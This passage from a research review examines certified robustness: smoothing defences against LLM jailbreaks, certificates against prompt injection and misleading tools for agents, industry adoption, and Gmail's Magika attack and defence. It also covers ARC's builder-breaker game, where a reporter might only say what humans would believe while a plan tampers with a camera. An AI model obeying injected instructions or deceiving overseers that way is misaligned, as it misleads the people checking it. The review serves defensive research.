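Cheng and colleagues' derivation and algorithm both use the condition pA − pB > 1 − 2c, which is much easier to meet than the sound condition. If each copy of a 20-token request shows 10 tokens and 99% of the vote is for refusal, their condition certifies the refusal against five changed tokens. But only 1.6% of copies would contain none of those five tokens, and the attacker could sway the other 98.4%. The sound condition doesn't certify the refusal against even one change here, because a single changed token appears in half the copies.

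They also call the certificate deterministic, although it rests on sampled votes with a typical error probability of 0.1%. Their threat model includes insertions and deletions, but the distance in their proof counts only substitutions.

With the corrected condition, the method has to hide most of the text. Certifying a 100-token request against ten changed tokens requires more than half the copies to hide all ten, even if the vote is unanimous. Each copy can then show at most six tokens, and few requests are recognisable from six random tokens. Smoothed image classifiers also need more noise for stronger certificates, which makes the image harder to recognise, but a picture has far more redundancy than a short request.

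#### Approaches to rewording

An alternative is to vote over paraphrases. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) does this with transformations that preserve a prompt's meaning, and reports a better balance of robustness and usefulness than earlier defences. The evidence comes from experiments with three models and three known attacks, so the result may not hold against new attacks.

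*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists paraphrase attacks among the most frequent threats to deployed systems and proposes a certificate based on embedding sensitivity. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text, so there is again a distance between inputs that can be bounded. But the certificate would help only if harmful paraphrases stay close together in the embedding, which is uncertain because the attacker chooses the wording. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends certificates to whole conversations, and *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends them to backdoors.

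### Models that also read images

Multimodal models take pictures as well as text, so researchers can add Gaussian noise to the picture and reuse the original theorem. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) identifies two obstacles. The theorem applies to a classifier with a fixed list of labels, while these models write free text. Each certificate also requires running the model on many noisy samples, which takes much longer with a large model. The paper studies how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples, so that developers can use fewer. It also tests its certificates against jailbreaks.

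Most of this work certifies one part of the system. According to *PDA* (2026), existing methods mostly smooth the image or its embedding, for particular architectures and classification tasks. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that it is still difficult to certify the whole process, from combining image and text to generating an answer. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) addresses attacks that combine different kinds of change. An ℓ2 certificate for the image still has the limits described earlier, and it does not cover changes to the text, such as a reworded question.

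### Agents and injected instructions

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as web search and email. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection test cases, on which attacks against an agent built with GPT-4 succeeded about a quarter of the time. It finds that current defences only partially reduce the risk.

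A bound on added text fits injections better than jailbreaks, because in an injection an honest user writes the request and the attacker only adds material. But a web page can hold thousands of tokens, so a limit of six or twenty added tokens is of little use. Certificates for agents have therefore started to limit things other than the length of the addition.

One option is to certify an answer against a limited number of corrupted sources. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) describes RobustRAG, a defence for systems that look up passages before answering. RobustRAG processes each passage separately and then combines the results. If each of ten passages contributes one vote and an attacker controls two, a lead of more than four votes is safe whatever those two passages contain. This guarantee covers any rewording, but it fails if the attacker can plant enough passages. It also works better for questions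 that can be answered from a single passage than for those that require combining several.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) gives a statistical guarantee about which tool an agent picks when someone adds misleading tools to its list. A language model generates realistic names and descriptions for the added tools, and the certificate bounds the agent's behaviour over the distribution of these generated tools. *CAGE* (2026) describes an earlier version of the method as providing lower bounds on tool-selection accuracy. The method covers realistic wording better than a token count does, but it bounds average rather than worst-case behaviour. If the certificate guarantees the right choice 90% of the time, an attacker may still find descriptions among the other 10% and use them every time.

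The strongest guarantee depends on where text comes from, regardless of its content. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), every piece of data in an agent carries a label recording its source, which the program passes on with each operation. The paper proves noninterference, which means roughly that changing the untrusted data cannot change the probabilities of the results labeled as trusted, apart from whether the program finishes. One version of the theorem holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. A computer has checked the proofs, and they apply to the program that actually runs the agent. Two other 2026 papers, *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* and *CAGE*, propose certificates for an agent's actions and for its authority to take them.

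Noninterference covers every rewording because it doesn't depend on a distance between texts. It also holds however easily the language model can be fooled. But it doesn't make untrusted content true, so an agent that summarises a dishonest email will still produce a misleading summary. Many useful tasks, such as paying an invoice that arrives by email, also require untrusted text to influence what the agent does. The developer then has to relax the separation, and an attacker can try to exploit whatever the exception lets through.

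## What is known about use in practice

Mangal and colleagues remark that certified defences are not widely adopted. Cullen and colleagues similarly write that certification projects have remained at "low levels of technology readiness", meaning they are closer to laboratory prototypes than to products. Neither paper cites a count of users or names a product that relies on a certificate. Both groups work on certification and would have had good reason to mention such a product, so their assessment carries some weight. Direct evidence is harder to find because surveys of companies that use machine learning mostly cover attacks and security in general.

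### What companies report

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. Three organisations said they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said they didn't, and three government bodies gave no usable answer. (The paper's introduction instead puts the number without the right tools at 25 of 28.) If the answers are accurate, at most three of the 25 that answered clearly could have been using certificates. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Ten said corrupted training data was the attack that would hurt them most, six said model theft and two said adversarial examples. One security analyst, who worried mainly about phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked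 "futuristic".

Attacks also seem to be rare, or at least rarely noticed. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 24 had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Only five described an attack on the machine learning itself, and three of those attacks were evasion, which means changing an input to get a wrong output. In one, job seekers had spammed a recruitment system to improve their results. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

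Many of these practitioners considered evasion irrelevant to their work. Eleven said an attacker couldn't reach the model's inputs, ten said the attack didn't fit their use of the model, and seven said nobody would have a motive. Four said they had a defence in place. Grosse and colleagues quote one of the four, who listed access controls, logging, monitoring and encryption. These are ordinary computer security measures and do not make the model more robust.

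*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey, of 271 practitioners, that compared research assumptions with what companies allow. Companies generally either let outsiders query the model and see its outputs or give them no access at all. Even research on attackers who can only send queries tends to assume more queries than companies permit. Certificates usually assume an even stronger attacker who knows the whole model. But the survey found that the basic conditions for every type of attack it covered, including evasion, occur in practice.

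These surveys are only indirect evidence that certificates are not widely used, because none of them set out to count certified defences. They would also miss some of the most likely users. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that the organisations they studied had no physical products such as cars or drones, and the 2023 survey left out people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. A supplier that verifies a small aircraft controller for a regulator may never publish that it did so. The low number of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, since Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers couldn't detect an attack on a model.

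More recent research hasn't filled the gap. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews in which Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners knew little about security threats because their employers prioritized functionality. The paper sets out to test whether time and money affect the adoption of security practices, which is closer to the question of why certificates go unused.

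### The nearest exceptions

A certificate could be used to protect a running system, or to support its approval before release by showing a regulator or customer that the model behaves as required. The second use is easier because the verifier has far more time.

The ACAS Xu networks, for which verifiers settled every benchmark problem in the 2025 competition, are the best-known candidates for such an approval. They are research prototypes that compress the large tables of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into small neural networks. Their five inputs are quantities such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, so an engineer can state a requirement in physical terms, for example that the network must not recommend a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away and slow. A proof of such a requirement covers a whole range of flight situations rather than a small radius around one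 input. It could form part of a case for approval, but the competition only tested verifiers, and its results don't show that any regulator has accepted such a proof.

Mangal and colleagues point to research on proving the safety of larger systems that use neural networks to interpret camera images. This work addresses what a regulator would need to approve a vehicle, since the regulator cares more about the vehicle than about its classifier. However, Mangal and colleagues present it as research, not as a record of approved systems. Certified malware detection, described in the previous section, is also still at the research stage. Huang and colleagues evaluated it on collections of files, not in a working antivirus product.

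Siva Kumar and colleagues list CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as tools that let commercial engineers test robustness to some degree by attacking their models. They describe formal verification of large industrial models as a direction for future research.

### A defence that Google deployed

Gmail is an unusually well-documented case of a company choosing a defence for a running product. Google uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file, so that Gmail can send it to a suitable malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika with Google's permission in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. They could make it misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats by changing 13 bytes without breaking the file. They also sent a malicious PDF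 through Gmail to their own account, but had to remove its file extension first.

Magika's developers had said that they had not designed it to resist such attacks. Google adopted it anyway because it was more accurate than the older rules and sent 11% more files to specialised scanners.

The production model was at first identical to the public one, so attackers could study an exact copy. Nasr and colleagues tried to make the two differ enough that attacks on the public copy would fail on Gmail. Retraining the same network from a different random start cut the success rate of 10-byte attacks built on one public model to 35%. But an attacker who trained several substitute models and fooled them all at once regained most of the lost success rate. Changing the network's architecture or the parts of the file it reads had similar weaknesses.

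The group also tried adversarial training. Training against 10-byte changes lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it below 90%. Attacks larger than those used in training still succeeded almost every time. They dropped the method because even a small loss of accuracy affects millions of users, and because an attacker could train substitute models in the same way.

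The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes before the network reads them. It uses a secret key to apply one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to blocks of 16 bytes. This adds less than a microsecond per file, and even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The defence has no proof of robustness, and an attacker who obtains the key and the model can still break it. Changing enough bytes at random can also cause errors. Nasr and colleagues accept these limits because they wanted to make attacks hard enough that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system.

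They tested no certified defence, but the deletion smoothing of Huang and colleagues gives an idea of how one might have performed. To certify a file against 13 changed bytes, that method could use only about 80 of the 1,536 bytes in each vote, even if the votes were unanimous. Against 50 changed bytes, it could use about 21. Gmail would also have to run the network many times per file. Most common file formats let an attacker change more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes without breaking the file, so neither certificate would stop a determined attacker.

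### Why certificates go unused

The surveys don't separate the possible causes of low use, which include lost accuracy, the computation each query needs, retraining, small certified radii and a lack of demand. Comparing defences helps to separate them, because each defence avoids some of these problems.

**Computation per query.** Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing, constraint solving and linear relaxations too computationally demanding for checking live inputs. Lipschitz certificates avoid this problem, but neither Mangal and colleagues nor Cullen and colleagues report a product that uses one. Computation per query also matters much less for an evaluation before release. The computation required probably rules out smoothing for most live services, but it can't explain why companies don't use the faster methods.

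Ten of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed relied on machine learning services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and some expected the provider to handle security. Customers of these services usually can't retrain the model, which rules out certified training and Lipschitz networks. They could avoid retraining by using smoothing, which doesn't need access to the model's weights, but at Cohen's settings each certificate would require 100,000 paid queries.

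Model size may matter less than the research suggests. Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that companies' datasets often have fewer features, or input values, than those in security research. Verifiers do best on small inputs, so many companies' models might be easier to certify than an ImageNet classifier. The difficulty with these models would be choosing a meaningful norm, because a one-unit change in a customer's age is not comparable to one in income.

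Even a large certified radius can be hard to use. Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know the data, because every other natural input might lie within that distance, or none might.

The settings that give the largest certificates may also be the wrong ones for stopping attacks. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothing as a practical defence on 200 ImageNet pictures, against three attacks that used only the returned label and up to 2,000 queries. Fooling the smoothed classifier took changes at least 30 times larger than the certified radius. Much of this gap is probably due to the weakness of the attacks, since the certificate-guided attack described earlier, which had full access to the model, needed much smaller changes.

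An operator who faces only attackers of this weaker kind has much more protection than the certificate guarantees. Raising the noise level σ from 0.05 to 0.15 did not make the classifier much harder to fool, but it increased the loss of clean accuracy from 3% to 12%. Using fewer noisy copies made the attacks less effective, because the vote near a decision boundary then varied between queries and disrupted the attacker's search for that boundary. The operator would therefore choose little noise and few copies, whereas a large certificate requires a lot of both. An attacker might overcome some of this disruption by repeating each query to average out the randomness, so the advantage of using few copies is less certain than the loss of the certificate.

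Doubts that practitioners face adversarial examples at all go back at least to 2020, when *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* called it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems and noted that attackers have other methods. In 2022, Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities summed up the problem as "real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient shows how each input value affects the model's error, and most attacks in the research literature depend on it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any real attacker who had used gradients to build an adversarial example.

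The usual explanation, given by Nasr and colleagues, is that an adversarial example is rarely the easiest way to achieve an attacker's goal. Someone who wants to fool an image classifier can change the brightness or contrast, or keep trying pictures until one works. The case for resource-intensive defences is even weaker in network intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in computer traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders can't see the detector's gradients or query it, and that the properties of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. It concludes that most defences against gradient-based attacks in this field use a lot of resources for little benefit.

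*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had presented as real attacks, most of them from a public list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. In others, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. The paper argues that companies can often reduce the risk more cheaply by means other than making the model robust.

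The Gmail attack partly fits this description, because researchers carried it out with permission. But it shows that a standard gradient-based attack can work against a major product, and that an attacker could have a clear motive for using it. Even if attackers have easier methods now, those may not stay easier once a company starts defending against them.

Adversarial training helps show how much the weakness of the guarantees matters. It gives no certificate, but it works on large networks, adds no computation to a query, and usually reduces accuracy less than certified training does. If small radii and slow verifiers were the main obstacles to deployment, we would expect companies to use adversarial training instead. Gmail did not, and a loss of two percentage points in accuracy was already a serious objection there.

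This is one decision about one model, and other companies may use adversarial training without disclosing it. But it suggests that stronger certificates alone would not lead companies to use certification. Even if a certificate had a much larger radius and took no extra compute to run, the model would still have to keep nearly all of its accuracy, and the company would have to believe that someone might attack the model in the way the certificate covers.

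### Is certification still worthwhile?

Mangal and colleagues ask whether adversarial examples are "of limited practical relevance" and not worth the resources researchers devote to them. They conclude that this research is worth continuing because they see norm-bounded robustness as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses.

Part of their case for robustness applies even without attackers. In one of their examples, a model labels a cat as a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball, which the model has learned to associate with dogs. They regard adversarial examples as evidence of the same fault, because a meaningless pattern of pixel changes shouldn't affect the label. On this view, a hospital should care about robustness even if nobody attacks its scans. They also cite research linking norm-bounded robustness to models that adapt better to new tasks, are easier to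 interpret and cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

This partly answers the objection about demand, but it supports robust training more than it supports certificates. Adversarial training can also discourage a model from relying on meaningless patterns, and a hospital that worries about unreliable features rather than attackers has less need for a guarantee against the worst possible change.

Mangal and colleagues also consider the objection that a model is only one part of a larger system, so making it robust may not make the system safe. They call this question relatively unexplored and point to studies of camera-based systems in which a more accurate vision model allowed stronger formal guarantees for the whole system. In practice, models trained for robustness also tended to be more accurate on the inputs where they were locally robust, so a robustness check is useful for deciding which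 outputs to trust. But this evidence doesn't show that certified training makes the whole system safer, because the stronger guarantees came from higher accuracy, and certified training usually lowers overall accuracy.

They doubt that larger models and more data will solve the problem, because adversarial examples are unlike the natural inputs that a larger dataset would add. They also note that the largest models of the time were still vulnerable, especially with standard training.

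They argue for proofs in particular on the grounds that a certificate ends the cycle of defences and stronger attacks, at least within its threat model. They accept that certifying ordinary networks after training is unlikely to become practical at large scale, and think researchers who focus only on this take too narrow a view. They put their hopes in Lipschitz-bounded training, where certified accuracy at the usual small ℓ2 radius had risen by more than half on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 within a few years. The practical value they claim therefore depends partly on further progress.

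Cullen and colleagues also want certification research to continue, but they warn that current certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Words such as "certified" and "guarantee" suggest complete protection. A company that believes its model is certifiably robust might skip other security measures, which would leave it exposed to every attack the certificate doesn't cover. They compare this with differential privacy, where companies can advertise a mathematical guarantee while saying little about how much privacy it provides.

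They note that ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, both treat security as continuous monitoring and assessment. A certificate could contribute to that process but can't replace it. They suggest that a small organisation might satisfy an auditor simply by recording certificates. Security theatre seems especially likely then, because the organisation could meet a formal requirement without asking whether the certified radius matters for its own risks.

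Cullen and colleagues accept in principle that a certificate improves security even if the protection is incomplete, but they argue that a false sense of security can draw attention away from other defences and make developers complacent. They also consider the objection that researchers write for technical users and can leave clear explanations until the methods are ready for wider use. They answer that technical users need to understand the limits now, and that people without technical training will increasingly make decisions based on these claims.

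They give no example of a company misled by a certificate, so their warning is mainly a prediction. If few companies use certificates, few can have relied on them too much. But the prediction is plausible, because Siva Kumar and colleagues found that many security analysts already assumed popular machine learning libraries were secure against these attacks. Analysts who trust a library without any guarantee may well put too much trust in one that is advertised as having a proof.

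To make certification more useful, Cullen and colleagues propose that researchers use a shared format to report computing time, memory use and how much of the work can run in parallel. Total computation alone can mislead, because smoothing needs many runs but can divide them among any number of processors, while bound propagation may need only one pass but a lot of memory. The annual verification competition shows that fair comparisons are possible, but it doesn't include smoothing or Lipschitz methods. Cullen and colleagues also ask for tests on data that resembles real uses, since results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not carry over to a company's own inputs.

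Cullen and colleagues want certification software to follow the example of OpenDP, an open-source project that provides tools for differential privacy. OpenDP's developers check both the code and the proofs behind it, and they build for general use instead of reproducing each new research result. Cullen and colleagues say that this approach quickly won support from researchers and developers. It also led to new research, because work on deployable privacy software revealed rounding problems that the theory had not accounted for. A similar library for certification would let companies try several methods on the same model and make errors in the code easier to find.

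These proposals would make certificates easier to adopt, but they wouldn't give a company a reason to want one. Shared reports on how much accuracy models lose with a certificate, and how much computing time it adds, would still help a company decide. It could look up the figures for a model like its own and compare them with those for simpler measures, such as Google's secret key.

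## Is certified robustness a precedent for proposals that survive review and go unused?

Researchers have kept improving certificates although few companies seem to want them. This may be because researchers judge each other's methods mainly by whether anyone can break them. A proof is the surest way to pass that test, even if the method is of little use. If this explanation is right, the researchers who now want proofs about much larger AI systems could also produce guarantees that few companies want.

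### Builder-breaker review

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, has turned the search for failures into an explicit procedure. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. The paper's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose forecast looks best. That plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must account for this to forecast the video correctly, so the goal is to train another component, the reporter, to tell people about it.

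A round of the game has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training method, such as training the reporter on easy cases where people know what happened, in the hope that it will also answer hard questions truthfully.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which the method might fail, including how the predictor works.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce, which translates the predictor's information into human terms.
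4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. For example, it might say whatever a person would believe after watching the video. It answers every easy question correctly, so training can't distinguish it from the good reporter, but it calls the diamond safe whenever a fake would fool people.
5. The builder can look for a contradiction in the breaker's case or argue that training would produce the good reporter after all.

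If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise the builder needs a new method. The breaker's case can be unlikely, as long as it is possible. Christiano and colleagues insist on this standard because they fear a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to replace it. The standard also lets them reject many methods on paper in the time one experiment would take.

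None of the methods in the Alignment Research Center's report survived. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the main contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard.

Research on adversarial examples went through a less formal version of this game, in which one group published a defence and another broke it. A certificate proves that no attack within its threat model can succeed. But the researchers who certify a defence choose the threat model themselves, whereas in the Center's game the breaker chooses the case, and the builder can't exclude it just because the method doesn't cover it.

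### The selection argument

The suspected link between review and disuse has four steps:

1. Reviewers favour methods that nobody can break.
2. A proof makes a method unbreakable, provided its authors narrow the claim until they can prove it.
3. Reviewers give little weight to what the method costs or whether anyone would use it.
4. Narrow, costly methods therefore survive review, and practitioners don't adopt them.

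This is an inference from the field's history. Testing it properly would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones. Cullen and colleagues support part of the third step. They write that publishing conventions favour improvements on the best existing results, that papers rarely compare the computing resources different methods need, and that certification research focuses on "improving bulk metrics on reference data sets". They criticise which improvements researchers pursue, but they don't argue that unbreakable methods crowd out useful ones.

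The first two steps fit much of the record. Stronger attacks broke most early defences that lacked proofs, while certificates survived because their claims were narrow. For instance, researchers usually test Lipschitz-bounded networks at a very small ℓ2 radius.

The third step doesn't hold for every review that looks for worst cases. Christiano and colleagues require a solution to roughly match a model without the safeguard in training computation, running time and performance on the original task. One proposal was to use AI assistants to help people understand everything the vault's AI understands. It failed because, as the breaker replied, training those assistants might take far more computation than training the vault's AI.

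But no proposal in the report passed when it had to make a broad claim, meet a worst-case standard and stay within a cost limit. Certificates for image classifiers also have to meet a worst-case standard, but their claims are much narrower and their cost has no fixed limit.

### How a useless classifier can score well

Research on randomized smoothing offers a more direct test of the third step, because many papers rank methods by a single score. This score, the average certified radius (ACR), is the mean certified radius over a test set, counting zero for every image the model misclassifies. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 smoothing papers published at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024. Ten used customised models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based that claim on ACR alone, without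 improving certified accuracy at every radius.

To see how the score can mislead, take a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture. Noise never changes its answer, so every vote is unanimous, and every real cat gets the largest radius that the number of votes can certify. If half the test pictures are cats, half get that radius and the rest get zero. Compare this with a classifier that labels every picture correctly, each time with 90% of the vote. At σ = 1, their ACRs are:

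| Noisy copies | Always answers "cat" | Always right, with 90% of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

Sun and colleagues give the first three rows, and the last follows from the same formulas. The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows. At the usual 100,000 copies, the classifier that is right only half the time scores about 50% higher than the one that is always right. Its score has no upper limit, because its largest certifiable radius keeps growing with the number of copies, while the other classifier's radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

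The trick is less effective with ten classes. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a classifier that always answers "cat" would score 0.19, below the 0.56 that Sun and colleagues report for ordinary training on noisy pictures. Noise doesn't reduce a constant classifier's accuracy, so its score rises in proportion to σ. At σ = 3 it would score 1.14, while the real network that Mohapatra and colleagues tested at that noise level had a mean radius of 0.32. Researchers usually compare methods at a shared σ of 1 or less, so a constant classifier is unlikely to win a published comparison.

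The average certified radius (ACR) also has a subtler bias that affects real networks. Raising the correct label's share of the vote on one picture from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to that picture's radius, while a picture whose correct label gets 55% of the vote has a radius of only 0.13σ. A network can therefore start to misclassify six of these 55% pictures and still raise its ACR by becoming slightly more certain about one easy picture.

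#### What favouring easy pictures gained

Sun and colleagues tested whether this bias could reproduce the field's progress. They started with ordinary training on noisy pictures and made three changes. Partway through training, they discarded the pictures that the network still misclassified on most noisy copies, which at σ = 1 made up 42% of the CIFAR-10 training set. They then trained more often on pictures with large certified radii. Finally, they replaced some of the random noise with noise of the same length that caused misclassification, because the network had little left to learn from random noise on easy pictures.

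The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in per cent. CAT-RS, from 2023, had the best ACR of the earlier methods.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Favouring easy pictures | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

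The new method had the highest ACR at all three noise levels tested on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, without the second change, it achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' improvement over ordinary noise training. In the table, ACR rises by 35% from the first row to the last, while the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unmodified pictures falls by more than nine percentage points. The earlier methods show the same pattern. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that could score well without ever learning some difficult faces.

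The gains at large radii are still real, with three times as many pictures certified at radius 1.5, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. Discarding hard pictures wasn't always harmful. At σ = 0.25, making only this change left accuracy at radius 0 almost the same (81.2% compared with 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy at every larger radius they list up to 0.75. Using only the misleading noise instead cut accuracy at radius 0 to 76.7%.

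These results support a weaker version of the third step. The papers disclosed the loss of accuracy, but the score behind many of their main claims gave little weight to that loss and none to computing time. Papers on interval bounds usually report clean and certified accuracy at a fixed radius, which makes the trade-off easier to see, although tuning on test images has inflated their results too.

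Sun and colleagues recommend publishing how the vote shares are distributed across the test set. Anyone could then estimate certified accuracy for a different number of noisy copies without running the network again. They estimate that their σ = 1 model would certify 31.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.5 with only 100 copies, if users accept a 1% chance of error per certificate. With 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, it certifies 36.5%. Cutting computation a thousandfold would therefore lower certified accuracy by about five percentage points. A company would need this kind of comparison, and ACR does not provide it.

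### Other reasons for narrow guarantees

If review selects against useful methods, we would expect reviewers to have rejected some defences that were broader or needed less compute because someone could break them. We can't tell from the published record what reviewers rejected, but it includes useful methods without proofs, such as adversarial training and Gmail's secret-key defence. So a proof isn't required, though it may help a paper through review.

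Researchers also had technical reasons to make narrow claims. Exact verification is NP-complete, and theorems limit the ℓ∞ radius that certificates based only on vote shares can guarantee on large images. Even reviewers who prized usefulness could not have accepted a broad certificate that was fast to compute, because nobody knew how to build one. Low demand could also explain the lack of use, even if peer review played no part.

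Anyone making this argument also has to account for how openly researchers reported the drawbacks. Gowal and colleagues, for example, published the steep loss of clean accuracy alongside their certificates for downscaled ImageNet. Reviewers who accepted such results knew about this loss and may reasonably have seen the work as a first step, since a research paper doesn't have to describe a finished product.

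Reviewers have also accepted criticism of the field. The International Conference on Machine Learning published Cohen and colleagues' smoothing paper in 2019 and the critiques by Sun and colleagues and by Cullen and colleagues in 2025. But papers had been using ACR since 2020, so the correction took about five years.

Work on certificates has also produced verifiers that can search for counterexamples in networks not trained for certification, or check an aircraft controller against a stated requirement. The fourth step leaves out these uses if it counts only products that issue certificates, although the known users of these verifiers are also mostly researchers.

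### The comparison with differential privacy

Weak early guarantees can also improve. Differential privacy, the database guarantee used in the first smoothing proof, adds noise and loses accuracy as a result, as smoothing does. Cullen and colleagues present its open-source software as a model for certification.

However, the relative error from differential privacy falls as a database grows. Suppose a health agency publishes the number of people with an illness and adds noise that typically changes the count by 10. The error is 20% for a village with 50 cases but 0.002% for a country with 500,000. The agency can use the same noise in both places because adding or removing one person changes either count by at most 1.

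In randomized smoothing, by contrast, every image needs its own noise, and collecting more images doesn't reduce the amount. Higher resolution helps with the ℓ2 radius but not with the ℓ∞ guarantee.

Differential privacy also fits its purpose more closely, because it limits what a published result can reveal about one person, whatever that person's record contains. An image certificate covers only changes within a norm bound, and many realistic attacks fall outside it. Differential privacy shows that a guarantee with substantial drawbacks can become practical, but better software alone won't remove the main obstacles to certifying images.

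### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. The approach has three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The proof may bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

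An image certificate is a small case of the same idea. Its specification is that the label must not change, and its threat model, which assumes that the attacker stays within a given radius, serves as its world model. The proof does not cover an attacker who uses a sticker, and a guaranteed safe AI would likewise lose its guarantee in situations that its world model gets wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to calculate the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps remains safe with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37% if p is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if p is one in a million. It is hard to show that p is that small when the system affects people or an economy.

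Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. World models range from none at all, through ones that human experts have fully checked, to ones derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for a person to read. Strong guarantees need one of the top three verifier levels, and they concede that reaching these currently imposes "a very high burden" even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software.

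Their examples differ greatly in how close they are to a proof:

| Task | Specification | World model | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate software from C to Rust | The new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw | Allowed inputs and what an attacker can do | Solved only for some simple kinds of program |
| Drive a car | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller set for a backup system | Roads, weather, other road users and passengers | People may behave differently from the model |
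| Diagnose disease | Precise diagnosis and effective treatment | The human body and its environment | Neither the goal nor the body has a complete formal description |

The paper doesn't estimate what a proof would require for these tasks. For software translation, the requirements could be quite different from those of certified robustness. The verifier checks the translated program, not the AI that wrote it, so developers can use the most capable model available and don't lose accuracy through special training. Each program also needs only one proof, whereas an image system must certify every new picture. A company may want software without security flaws even if it has no interest in AI safety.

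A self-driving car would need a much broader world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring its assumptions while the car is moving and switching to a backup system if they fail. They also note that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once used to them, which would undermine conclusions from earlier tests. For medical diagnosis, the specification mostly restates the goal, and a verifier would need an exact definition of an effective treatment before it could prove anything.

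#### What the critics dispute

In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to the world model. He says the approach hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to work directly on what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that engineers have understood the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that we should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls these the two most substantive critiques its author knew of.

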